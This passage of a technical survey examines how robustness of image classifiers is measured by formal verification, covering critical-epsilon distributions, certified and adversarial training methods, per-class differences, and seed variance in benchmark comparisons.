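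With fewer than 100 images in each group, the test isn't very sensitive. By the standard formula, two curves based on about 97 images each must be about 20 percentage points apart somewhere for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If a network were 10 points more robust on its training images at some radius, the test would usually miss it.

In ten of the 12 networks, the mean critical ε is lower on the test images than on the training images, by up to 11%, and in the other two it's the same to three decimals. These ten results aren't independent, because every network was tested on the same 100 test images, which may be a little harder than the 100 training images. The data fit a small difference about as well as they fit none, but they rule out a large one, such as networks that are robust only around the images they trained on.

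### Are the distributions log-normal?

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Its values are always positive and mostly fairly small, with a long tail of large ones. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test again to check whether each network's critical ε values fit this distribution. The test rejected a log-normal fit for only one of the 12 networks, net_256x4.

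If the distribution of critical ε values had a reliable shape, a researcher could measure a small sample of images, fit the curve, and estimate the share of all images that are robust at any radius. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could remove the need to evaluate large numbers of inputs.

But failing to reject a curve is weak evidence for it. With 97 images, the ordinary test rejects a curve only if the data differ from it by more than about 14 percentage points. The critical ε values of net_256x6, which passed, have a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal curve and a normal curve with those values are never more than about 9 points apart, so a sample of this size would often pass the test for both.

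The ordinary test also assumes that the curve was chosen before seeing the data. Bosman and colleagues fitted the log-normal curves in their appendix to the same 100 images, which brings the curves closer to the data. The usual correction, the Lilliefors test, lowers the limit for 97 images from about 14 points to about 9. A network that deviates from its curve by 10 or 12 points would pass the ordinary test but fail the corrected one.

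Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 further training images for five of the networks. The new values had nearly the same mean and spread as the old ones, but the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, especially of discrete data. Their point about discreteness is reasonable, since a single step on a grid of 0.002 can hold about 3% of the images for a network like net_256x6, while the test's limit with 400 images is only about 7 percentage points. But one would also expect the test to reject a larger sample if the log-normal shape were only roughly right. A test designed for data on a grid could distinguish between the two explanations.

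The fit matters most at the low end, where the fragile images are, and it looks poor there for net_256x6. A log-normal curve with this network's mean and standard deviation predicts that fewer than one image in a billion has a critical ε below 0.003, but the lowest value among its 97 training images was 0.001. That value could be too low because of an unsolved query, since each recorded value is a lower bound. If it is accurate, the distribution has more very fragile images than the curve predicts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to such a difference, because one image in 97 changes the cumulative distribution by only about one percentage point.

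Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) had earlier reported, in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, that the critical ε values of correctly classified images often follow a normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues say their own finding contradicts this.

It isn't clear that the two results conflict. Liu and colleagues used a complete verifier on only one network, which had three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. For the larger networks they used an incomplete verifier, which gives only a lower bound on each critical ε. On one larger convolutional network, they couldn't get exact values even after several days of computation. On the small network, the nonzero lower bounds ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact values. An error that varies this much between images can change the shape of a distribution, so the lower bounds can be normally distributed even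 if the exact values aren't. With about 100 images, it is also hard to tell a normal distribution from a log-normal one, so both groups may have had similar data.

Liu and colleagues also had a use for these measurements that doesn't depend much on the exact shape. Misclassified images had much lower values than correctly classified ones, so a system could refuse to answer when the value is low. On their convolutional MNIST network, refusing every input with a lower bound under 0.01 excluded 75% of the misclassified test images and only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

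### What adversarial training does to the distribution

Bosman and colleagues next trained new versions of nn, which had the lowest median critical ε, and relu_4_1024, which had the highest. They trained one version of each with FGSM at a radius of 0.2 and another with PGD at a radius of 0.3. On training images, the mean critical ε of nn rose from 0.030 to 0.188 with FGSM and 0.270 with PGD. For relu_4_1024, it rose from 0.073 to 0.244 and 0.290. The verification gaps stayed small, averaging 0.003 for all four new versions, so these increases are not a side effect of easier proofs.

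Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the critical ε across the entire set of verified images, not just for the most fragile images or those that were already robust, which they describe as surprising.

These distributions leave out misclassified images, which matters a lot for relu_4_1024. The distribution for its FGSM version covers all 100 test images, while the one for its PGD version covers only 77. On the whole test set, the FGSM version has a natural accuracy of 97.8% and the PGD version 78.2%. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3, however, the FGSM version scores 15.4%, against 63.2% for the PGD version.

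Adversarial training also made the networks harder to verify. For nn, 3 queries timed out with standard training, compared with 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD.

The log-normal shape mostly disappeared after adversarial training. On test images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it for all four adversarially trained versions of the two MNIST networks. But for GTSRB_6_256, a fully connected network trained on the GTSRB traffic signs, the test rejected the shape for the standard version and accepted it for the FGSM and PGD versions. The FGSM result is doubtful because a log-normal quantity can never be zero, and the lowest critical ε recorded for that version was zero on both training and test images. Bosman and colleagues declared the test invalid for the convolutional GTSRB networks for this reason.

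### Convolutional networks and DiffAI

For convolutional networks, Bosman and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on GPUs with an hour per query, and the answers became less precise even on MNIST. When the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the critical ε is wide, the recorded mean is only a lower bound on the true mean. Adding the average gap gives an upper bound.

On test images, the MNIST network convMedG with standard training had a recorded mean critical ε of 0.127 and an average gap of 0.016, so the true mean is between 0.127 and 0.143. PGD training at radius 0.3 raised this range to between 0.288 and 0.324, a clear improvement, without reducing natural accuracy. PGD training at radius 0.1 gave a range of 0.133 to 0.186, which overlaps with the standard network's range.

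Attacks suggest that the second network did improve. At ε = 0.2, its adversarial accuracy under a PGD attack was 40.6%, against 10.8% for the standard version. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so this isn't proof, but it fits Bosman and colleagues' view that the wide gaps may obscure some of the benefit.

They also tested DiffAI, which is a form of certified training because its loss contains a bound, although they list it as adversarial training. The distinction between the two kinds of training helps explain the results for convSmall, the smaller of the two convolutional MNIST networks.

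| Training of convSmall | Mean critical ε | Average gap | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.138 | 0.012 | 537 |
| DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.006 | 160 |
| PGD | 0.159 | 0.037 | 1,957 |

DiffAI made the network much easier to verify without significantly changing the mean, while PGD made it much harder. We would expect this pattern if training on a bound mainly improves how well the bound works. DiffAI also has the smallest gap, so we know its distribution most precisely.

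DiffAI raised the lowest critical ε on test images from 0.005 to 0.025, but adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2 fell from 21.3% to 14.8%. It seems to have made the network more robust on the most fragile images and less robust on some of the most robust ones. The standard network's minimum of 0.005 may partly reflect unsolved queries, since 76% of its test images had at least one between the safe and the broken radius.

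### How much remains unknown on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The search fails much more often on colour images. In the table below, "unsolved near the boundary" is the share of test images with at least one unsolved query between the largest safe radius and the smallest unsafe one. "No answer at all" means the verifier solved no query for that image at any radius. The search step was 0.002 on MNIST and one grey level, about 0.0039, on the other two datasets.

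| Dataset and network | Training | Unsolved near the boundary | No answer at all | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Standard | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| GTSRB, GTSRB_7_1024 | Standard | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| GTSRB, cnn_deep_game | Standard | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR_7_1024 | Standard | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
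| | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Standard | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

For the PGD version of conv_big, the average gap is nearly 12 grey levels. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 2 or 8 grey levels, so the uncertainty about a typical image is larger than either radius.

Of the 47 test images that the PGD version of CIFAR_7_1024 classified correctly, 29 had no answer and 14 (30%) had an unsolved query near the boundary. That leaves four images with a critical ε known to within one grey level. The share with an unsolved query near the boundary is lower than the standard version's 44% only because so many of the PGD version's images dropped out with no answer.

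Dropping the unsolved images could also bias the remaining sample, because images that are easy to verify may not be typical. For this reason, Bosman and colleagues did not add images they knew to be verifiable. They excluded CIFAR_7_1024 and all the convolutional CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks from further analysis.

FGSM training increased the mean critical ε of the fully connected GTSRB_6_256 network on test images. The true mean lies between 0.008 and 0.013 with standard training and between 0.023 and 0.042 with FGSM. PGD training probably also increased the mean for GTSRB_7_1024, another fully connected network, but the ranges overlap slightly, at 0.007 to 0.017 with standard training and 0.015 to 0.044 with PGD. Natural accuracy fell from 80.0% to 60.4% with FGSM and from 79.4% to 67.3% with PGD, so the averages in each comparison don't cover the same images.

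On CIFAR-10, the log-normal test often passed, including for the FGSM and PGD versions of conv_big. These passes are very weak evidence, because there were only about 20 usable images for each network. With a sample that small, the data can differ from a log-normal curve by roughly 30 percentage points before the test rejects the fit.

A longer time limit wouldn't necessarily fix these results. The fully connected GTSRB networks had 3,648 time-outs and no other errors, but the convolutional GTSRB networks had no time-outs and 6,852 other errors, and the CIFAR-10 networks had 871 time-outs and more than 100,000 other errors. Running out of memory was one cause of the other errors, and each graphics card had only 11 gigabytes. For the convolutional GTSRB networks and the CIFAR-10 networks, a card with more memory might well allow more proofs than a longer time limit.

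### Reducing a distribution to one number

Ranking networks by their full robustness distributions is awkward, so Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose a single number in *Robustness Margin*. The user picks an acceptable share of failures σ, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest ε at which no more than that share of correctly classified images fail. This is the σ-quantile of the robustness distribution. With 1,000 images and σ = 5%, it is close to the 50th smallest critical ε.

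The robustness margin was measured on net, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4, using up to 1,000 critical ε values per network. At σ = 5%, net and relu_4_1024 had equal margins, both higher than that of net_256x4. The order is very different for the mean critical ε, which in the earlier measurements was 0.073 for relu_4_1024, 0.072 for net_256x4 and 0.042 for net. Net does well on the robustness margin because it has few fragile images, and the margin doesn't reflect how much perturbation the robust images can tolerate.

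Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose than ε, because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. That seems right, but they point out that a different σ could change which network ranks first. A margin at 5% also doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% are. Because the margin counts only correctly classified images, a network can score well while misclassifying many others.

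Two methods estimate the margin from a sample, each with a confidence interval. The first makes no assumption about how the critical ε values are distributed. It sorts them and uses the binomial distribution to pick two as the ends of the interval. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second smallest to the eleventh smallest.

This method is unreliable with few images. For 20 images, the formula gives the interval from the smallest value to the fourth smallest. But there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 images falls below the true margin, in which case the whole interval is too high. The interval contains the true margin only about 63% of the time, not 95%. Reducing the 36% risk to the intended 2.5% requires at least 72 images.

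The second method assumes a log-normal distribution and uses the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on repeated random samples of their measured values. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust network reliably, while the first method needed at least 200. The log-normal intervals also overlapped with the best available estimate at every sample size, even for net_256x4, the only one of the three networks tested whose distribution had failed the log-normal test. These results are encouraging, but overlap is a lenient standard, and all three were MNIST networks with standard training. For adversarially trained networks like those that failed the log-normal test, the first method is the safer choice, even though it needs more images.

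To save computation, they recommend adding images gradually and recalculating until the two networks' intervals no longer overlap. In their experiments, a comparison at any one sample size rarely picked the wrong winner, except perhaps when the sample was tiny. Checking after every few images is riskier, because each check is another chance for the intervals to separate by luck. Anyone who follows this advice should decide beforehand how often to check, and use wider intervals to account for the repeated checks.

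## The same inputs on different networks: inputs, classes and random seeds

Robustness distributions differ between networks even when measured on the same images. A critical ε depends partly on the image, since some digits are ambiguous. It may also depend on the image's class and on the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Comparing several networks on the same images gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributes.

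### Whether networks agree on which images are fragile

Bosman and colleagues compared their 12 standard-trained MNIST networks two at a time. For each pair, they took the images that both networks classified correctly, ranked them by critical ε on each network, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

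On training images, the correlation averaged 0.55 over the 66 pairs and ranged from 0.18 to 0.82. On test images, it averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72.

A simple model helps to interpret these averages. Suppose an image's position in a network's ranking is the sum of a difficulty d that all networks share and a deviation e that is specific to that network and image. If the deviations are independent and equally large for every network, then

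correlation between two networks = var(d) / (var(d) + var(e)).

The correlation is then the share of the variation that comes from the image alone, which is a little over half on training images and about two fifths on test images. The rest depends on which network classifies the image.

This model is too simple, because the wide range of correlations shows that some networks have more in common than others. The highest correlation on training images, 0.82, is between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, which have similar architectures. The four networks whose names begin with "net" have pairwise correlations of 0.66 to 0.74. The average correlation between relu_4_1024 and the other 11 networks is only about 0.35, and its correlation with net is the lowest of any pair on both training and test images.

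Bosman and colleagues suggest that an image's robustness depends partly on the network's architecture. That is plausible, but networks with similar names may also come from the same source and share a training recipe, which would produce the same pattern. They note that the pattern might not hold for similar architectures trained in different ways.

The verifier located nearly all of these critical ε values to within one step of 0.002, which is small compared with the differences between images. The low correlations therefore reflect real differences in which digits are fragile on each network, for example between net and relu_4_1024, rather than imprecision in the verifier.

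The correlation is lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, it falls from 0.74 to 0.27, too large a drop to be chance with nearly 100 images in each group. Bosman and colleagues think that training makes the networks' robustness more similar on the images they all learned from than on new ones. However, every pair shares the same 100 test images, so the 61 drops are not independent evidence. A different draw of 100 images might give a smaller average drop.

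These correlations measure something different from the well-known finding that adversarial examples often transfer, so that an altered image that fools one network also fools another. Bosman and colleagues point out that two networks can both fail on the same altered image even if one would already have failed after a much smaller change.

### Images that every certified network fails on

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measured agreement among six networks with the same CNN-7 architecture, each trained with a different certified training method, by counting how many could be certified on each of the 10,000 test images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, there were 452 images on which none of the six could be certified.

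They compared the counts with what would happen if the networks failed independently. The six networks have an average certified accuracy of p = 93.81%. If each one had this accuracy and failed at random, the expected number of images certified for exactly k networks would be

10,000 × C(6, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks out of six. For k = 6, this gives 10,000 × 0.9381⁶, or 6,816 images. For k = 0, it gives 10,000 × 0.0619⁶, or about 0.0006 of an image.

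| Networks certified on the image | MNIST, 0.3: observed | MNIST, 0.3: expected | CIFAR-10, 8/255: observed | CIFAR-10, 8/255: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 452 | 0 | 5,206 | 766 |
| 1 | 73 | 0 | 679 | 2,457 |
| 2 | 53 | 2 | 487 | 3,283 |
| 3 | 51 | 39 | 388 | 2,339 |
| 4 | 80 | 445 | 387 | 937 |
| 5 | 111 | 2,698 | 585 | 200 |
| 6 | 9,180 | 6,816 | 2,268 | 18 |

An average network in this group fails on about 619 MNIST images, and nearly three quarters of those failures are on the 452 images on which all six networks fail. The six networks' other 1,001 failures also tend to fall on the same images. If they were spread at random over the remaining 9,548 images, about 917 images would have exactly one failure and only about one would have three or more. The actual numbers are 111 and 177. Many images therefore lie somewhere between easy and impossible.

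Mao and colleagues conclude that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty, and suggest that training could start with the easier ones. Before accepting this conclusion, it helps to know how many of these failures are misclassifications, successful attacks or time-outs.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, most of the 452 shared failures are failures of robustness. The most accurate of the six networks misclassifies 126 unaltered test images, so at most 126 of the 452 can be images that all six misclassify unaltered. Time-outs explain at most 78 failures on any one network, because the largest difference between adversarial and certified accuracy is 0.78 percentage points, or 78 images. For each network, at least 374 of the 452 images are therefore either misclassified or have a known adversarial example.

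The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence about robustness. At ε = 8/255, even the most accurate network misclassifies 4,572 unaltered images, so up to 4,572 of the 5,206 shared failures could be ordinary classification errors. The MNIST result at ε = 0.1 has the same problem, since all six networks failed on 93 images and the most accurate one misclassifies 82 unaltered images. Repeating the count on images that all six networks classify correctly would show how much of the agreement is due to robustness.

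Independence is also a weak baseline. Any variation in difficulty between images will produce more shared failures than independent networks would have, and a smudged "4" is probably harder than a clear "1". It is more useful to know how much the networks share, and these were similar from the start. All six methods rely on interval bounds, and Mao and colleagues trained every network in the main benchmark on the same data with the same random seed.

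The architecture and the verifier did vary. A smaller network, CNN-5, trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, failed on 771 images. The corresponding CNN-7 failed on 620, and CNN-5 also failed on 526 of those. If the failures were independent, the two networks would be expected to share about 48 (771 × 620 / 10,000). Treating each image as a pass or a fail, the correlation between the two networks is about 0.74.

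That is well above the average of 0.39 between Bosman and colleagues' networks on test images, although a correlation of passes and fails isn't directly comparable with a correlation of ranks. The difference suggests that some of the difficulty that seems intrinsic to an input is specific to networks trained with interval bounds. A digit on which all six of these networks fail might be fairly robust on a network trained differently.

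Changing the verifier made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, MN-BaB and a second verifier, OVAL, certified the same 6,436 images and failed on the same 3,549, disagreeing on only 15. They agreed much more closely than the verifiers König and colleagues compared on a broader set of networks, but Mao and colleagues note that both tools use the same underlying principles.

### Differences between classes

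A network can score well overall and still be fragile on one class, which matters if mistakes on that class are especially serious. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the critical ε separately for each digit. They used three standard-trained MNIST networks, net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024, and randomly drew 100 training and 100 test images from each of the ten classes. As before, they left out misclassified images. About 2% of the cases had time-outs or memory errors.

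The ten digit classes form 45 pairs per network, and each pair was compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. On test images, the difference was significant at the 5% level for 36 pairs on relu_4_1024, 33 on net and 38 on net_256x4. Chance alone would produce two or three significant pairs per network.

For 82 of the 107 significant pairs, the p-value rounds to 0.000. With 100 images per digit, a p-value this small means that the share of robust images differs between the two digits by at least about 29 percentage points at some radius.

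The digits 0 and 1 stand out the most. On two of the networks, 0 differs significantly from every other digit, and on the third, net, it differs from all but 8. The digit 1 differs significantly from every other digit on net and from all but one on the other two networks. The test found no significant difference between 5 and 2 or between 5 and 6 on any of the three networks.

Unequal accuracy does not explain these differences in robustness. On net, test accuracy ranges only from 96.8% for the digits 4 and 9 to 99.0% for 0, yet 33 of the 45 pairs of digits differ in robustness. (The same table lists an overall test accuracy of 99.6% for net, but this seems to be its training accuracy, because no digit exceeds 99.0% on test images.) On relu_4_1024, accuracy varies much more, from 82.9% for 8 to 99.7% for 1. The distributions leave out misclassified images, so they understate how badly this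 network handles the digit 8.

How robustness varies across classes depends partly on the network. The digits 2 and 3 have clearly different robustness distributions on relu_4_1024 but not on the other two networks. Bosman and colleagues also compared each digit across networks and found significant differences in all 30 comparisons on test images. These differences alone don't show that the variation across classes depends on the network, because one network being more robust overall would also produce significant differences for every digit. But they also report that a network can be more robust than another on one class and less robust on a different class, which an overall difference can't explain.

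The larger sample also changes the earlier finding that critical ε values don't differ significantly between training and test images. With about 1,000 images per group instead of 100, they differed significantly on the network called net but still not on the other two, which is consistent with a small but real difference.

Some mistakes matter more than others. Bosman and colleagues give the example of a sign for a 130 km/h speed limit, which a car had better not read as a stop sign, while reading it as 120 km/h would do little harm. They therefore took images of the digit 9 and measured how large a change was needed to turn each one into each of the other nine digits. The ordinary critical ε is the smallest of these nine values:

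critical ε = min over wrong classes j of (critical ε towards class j).

On test images, 92 of the 108 comparisons between target digits were significant, so a network's robustness clearly depends on which wrong answer is considered. A network with a low critical ε may therefore still be very robust against the one mistake its user cares about. The digit 9 was chosen because earlier work had found that its error rates varied the most between target digits, so other digits would probably show smaller differences.

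All of these results are on MNIST, where no class is more important than any other. In 2024, Bosman and colleagues said that they were running the same experiments on the GTSRB traffic signs and intended to develop a fairness measure, but they do not appear to have published a later version. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) propose a fairness measure for a different certified score, the GREAT Score. They split the GREAT Score into one value per class and measure the inequality between classes with four indices from welfare economics.

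### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

The networks compared so far differed in architecture or training method, but Le and Cao changed only the random seed. They trained ten small residual networks (ResNet4, a four-layer design with shortcuts between layers) on MNIST, using standard training, and ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for up to five minutes per query. When they repeated the experiment on photographs of Mars, the results varied less between seeds.

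| ε on MNIST | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation of the certified share was about 500 times larger. The best and worst seeds were as much as 83 points apart.

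The factor of 500 overstates the contrast because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the accuracies could not differ much. Under this rule, networks with different seeds may also have trained for different lengths of time.

Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and counted the proofs in each. At ε = 0.007, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other (the correlation across the ten networks was 0.986), so the standard deviation of 28.9 points is not a fluke of the choice of images. It is uncertain with only ten seeds, but by the usual formula even the low end of its 95% interval is about 20 points.

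### How a small shift becomes a large spread

A spread this wide doesn't require the networks to be very different. Suppose that the critical ε values for one network follow a log-normal curve with median m, and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of s. The share of images certified at radius ε is then

Φ( ln(m/ε) / s ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Take s = 0.15, which means that most images are within about 15% of the median, and evaluate three imaginary networks at ε = 0.007:

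- With a median of 0.006, ln(0.006/0.007) / 0.15 = −1.03, and 15% of images are certified.
- With a median of 0.007, the logarithm is 0, and 50% are certified.
- With a median of 0.008, ln(0.008/0.007) / 0.15 = 0.89, and 81% are certified.

The three networks' medians differ by at most 0.002, or half a grey level, yet their certified shares range from 15% to 81%. The spread is this large only at values of ε where the certified share falls steeply. At ε = 0.003, all three networks would be certified on almost every image, and at ε = 0.02 on almost none.

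The same model reproduces Le and Cao's table quite well if the networks' median critical ε values also follow a log-normal curve and vary between seeds about as much as critical ε varies between images. Both spreads have to be about 12% to match the fall in the mean from 81.6% to 22.3%. The model then predicts standard deviations of 21, 29 and 23 points at the three radii, close to the measured 22.3, 28.9 and 20.5. A difference of about 12% between seeds in the typical critical ε would therefore be enough to explain the result. This is only a fit to published averages, and measuring the critical ε values of the ten networks would test it directly.

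Le and Cao looked for radii like these by choosing a range in which the mean certified share was high at the smallest radius and low at the largest. This is a sensible way to find the interesting region, but it also guarantees that the range includes the part where the share falls steeply.

### Robustness or ease of proof?

Another reason to be careful with the 28.9 points is that a radius of 0.007 is less than two grey levels, and standard-trained MNIST networks usually tolerate much more. The two convolutional networks that Bosman and colleagues tested had mean critical ε values of at least 0.127 and 0.138 with standard training, nearly 20 times that radius. It would be surprising if half of all digits had an adversarial example at 0.007 on a network with 99.4% accuracy.

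The spread between images in Le and Cao's data is also oddly narrow. A spread of 12% fits their data, but for net_256x6, one of the fully connected networks, the logarithms of the critical ε values have a standard deviation of about 0.47, roughly four times as large.

Unsolved queries would explain both. Queries get harder as the radius grows, and beyond some radius the verifier can no longer finish within five minutes. If that limit depends mainly on the network, proofs would stop at a similar radius for most images, well below the radius at which adversarial examples appear. Networks whose seeds happened to produce fewer unstable neurons would then have a higher certified share without being more robust.

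Le and Cao report only the number of proofs, not how many of the other queries ended in a counterexample and how many timed out. ResNet4 may also be more fragile than the networks that Bosman and colleagues tested. A PGD attack on the same 100 images would take very little computation and would probably show whether the networks are fragile or just hard to verify. If it rarely succeeded at ε = 0.007, most of the variation between seeds would come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify.

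### Are published improvements smaller than seed noise?

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and noted the largest improvement in each, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao argue that such results are unconvincing because the gains are all below 28.9 points. They also used a chi-square test and found that the standard deviation on MNIST almost certainly exceeds 9.85 points.

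The test compares quantities from different kinds of networks, because Le and Cao used standard training for their ten networks, while the surveyed papers propose methods meant to make networks certifiably robust. The standard deviation of 28.9 points is also the largest that Le and Cao found at any radius they tried on MNIST. The papers' gains are worthless only if the papers' own networks vary this much at the radii they report.

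Mao and colleagues provide the missing measurements for six certified training methods in an appendix, which reports the mean and standard deviation of each network's certified accuracy over three training seeds. The table below gives the range of the six standard deviations, their pooled value, and the mean certified accuracy of plain IBP and of the best method. TAPS and STAPS combine interval bounds with attacks.

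| Dataset and ε | Standard deviations | Pooled | IBP | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.06 | 98.25% | 98.50% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.12 | 93.82% | 93.90% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.09–0.68 | 0.42 | 55.32% | 64.00% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18–0.62 | 0.35 | 34.99% | 35.32% (STAPS) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.19–0.42 | 0.26 | 19.87% | 27.49% (MTL-IBP) |

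The largest of the 30 standard deviations is 0.68 points, less than a fortieth of Le and Cao's figure. Certified accuracy was about as stable as natural accuracy, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 0.72 points. Three seeds are too few to estimate any single standard deviation reliably, but each pooled value uses 18 networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where results varied most across seeds, the upper end of the 95% interval for the pooled standard deviation is only about 0.7 points.

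One of the 11 papers, the one that introduced SABR, can be checked directly. Le and Cao list its largest gain as 7.26 points. Mao and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.62 for SABR, so that gain is far larger than the variation between seeds. Their measurements don't cover the papers on randomized smoothing or Lipschitz bounds, where seeds might matter more or less.

Certified training probably reduces the variation in two ways. It leaves very few queries unsolved, so chance differences in which ones the verifier solves hardly matter. It also trains the network to be provably robust at the radius later used for testing. If few images have a critical ε close to that radius, a small shift in the curve changes the result for few images. Standard training has no target radius, and Le and Cao tested their standard-trained networks at a radius where a small shift changes the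 result for the most images.

Their warning does apply to small gains. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the means of five of the six methods are within 0.43 points of each other, which is about the size of the noise. In the main benchmark, which used a single seed, MTL-IBP came first and STAPS fifth, but STAPS has the highest mean over three seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, the best method's lead over IBP is about 20 times the pooled standard deviation.

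Selective reporting makes the small gains even less reliable. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and published only the best result. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which would add roughly 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A new method could therefore seem to beat an equally good older one if its result is the best of three seeds and the older one's comes from a single seed.

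Le and Cao also object to picking the seed with the best certified score, because this amounts to tuning on the test set. Their objection holds if the same images are used to pick the seed and to report its score. But someone who needs one robust network can train several, choose one using some images, and verify it on others. The correlations of 0.966 or more between the two halves suggest that on MNIST the choice would carry over to new images.

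The smaller the gain, the more seeds a comparison needs. If each method has a standard deviation of σ between seeds and researchers train n networks per method, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a gain g to be at least twice its standard error, n must be at least 8σ²/g². With σ = 0.42, a gain of half a point needs six seeds per method, and a gain of two points needs only one if σ is already known. With σ = 28.9, even the largest gain in Le and Cao's survey would need 69 seeds per method.

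## Controlled comparisons of training methods

The largest differences between certified training methods exceed eight points, well above the seed noise of about half a point. Published scores are still hard to compare because papers use different code, verifiers and time limits, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than older ones. CTBENCH and the later study by Kaulen and colleagues remove most of these differences, leaving mainly the loss, the number that training reduces. Each method computes it from a different estimate of the worst error in the ε-ball.

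### How the losses differ

A toy network with one input x, a ball of [−1, 1] and two ReLU neurons is enough to compare them. Its margin is

m = 1 + 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x).

The margin equals 1 − ReLU(x), so its smallest true value is 0, at x = 1. With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 at the unaltered input x = 0 and 0.69 at the worst point.

On this network, the attack in PGD training would find x = 1, so the loss would be the exact worst-case value, 0.69.

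IBP training computes its loss from the lowest margin that interval arithmetic allows. Each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so the bound is 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 and the loss is 2.13, about three times the true worst-case loss. Training can reduce this loss without making the network more robust. For example, changing the weights 2 and −3 to 0 and −1 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the interval bound to 0 and lowers the loss to 0.69.

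CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers and then bounds the output with straight lines. In the toy network it can replace the first ReLU with the lower line x and the second with the upper line (x + 1)/2. The margin is then at least 1 + 2x − 1.5(x + 1) = 0.5x − 0.5. This is never below −1, which gives a loss of 1.31.

SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it finds. The box has radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the attack finds x = 1, and the box that fits inside the ball is [0.8, 1]. Interval bounds give a lowest margin of 1 + 2·0.8 − 3·1 = −0.4, for a loss of 0.91.

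TAPS splits the network in two. It computes intervals for the first layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers, searching within those intervals. The attack evaluates the later layers exactly at each point it tries, so it avoids the interval error those layers would add, though it may miss the worst point. The toy network has no ReLU after the split, so TAPS gets the same −2 as IBP. STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box.

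MTL-IBP averages the PGD and IBP losses with a weight α:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

The toy network's loss falls from 1.41 at α = 0.5 to 0.71 at α = 0.01, just above the true worst case. In a deep network, a weight of 0.01 can still have a large effect because the interval loss may be many times larger than the attack loss.

With SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, the training loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The final proofs are still valid, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

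The extra attacks lengthen training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train with IBP, 10 with MTL-IBP and 31 with TAPS, which attacks each class separately.

### The same architecture and tuning effort

Every network in CTBENCH's main comparison is a CNN-7, and MN-BaB verifies each one with the same time limit. Mao and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, including the older ones. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales neuron values using averages over a batch of images.

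The settings still differ between methods. For the test at 2/255, for example, SABR networks were trained at 3/255 and IBP networks at 2/255. The benchmark therefore compares the best version found of each method, which is what most users want, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
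|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
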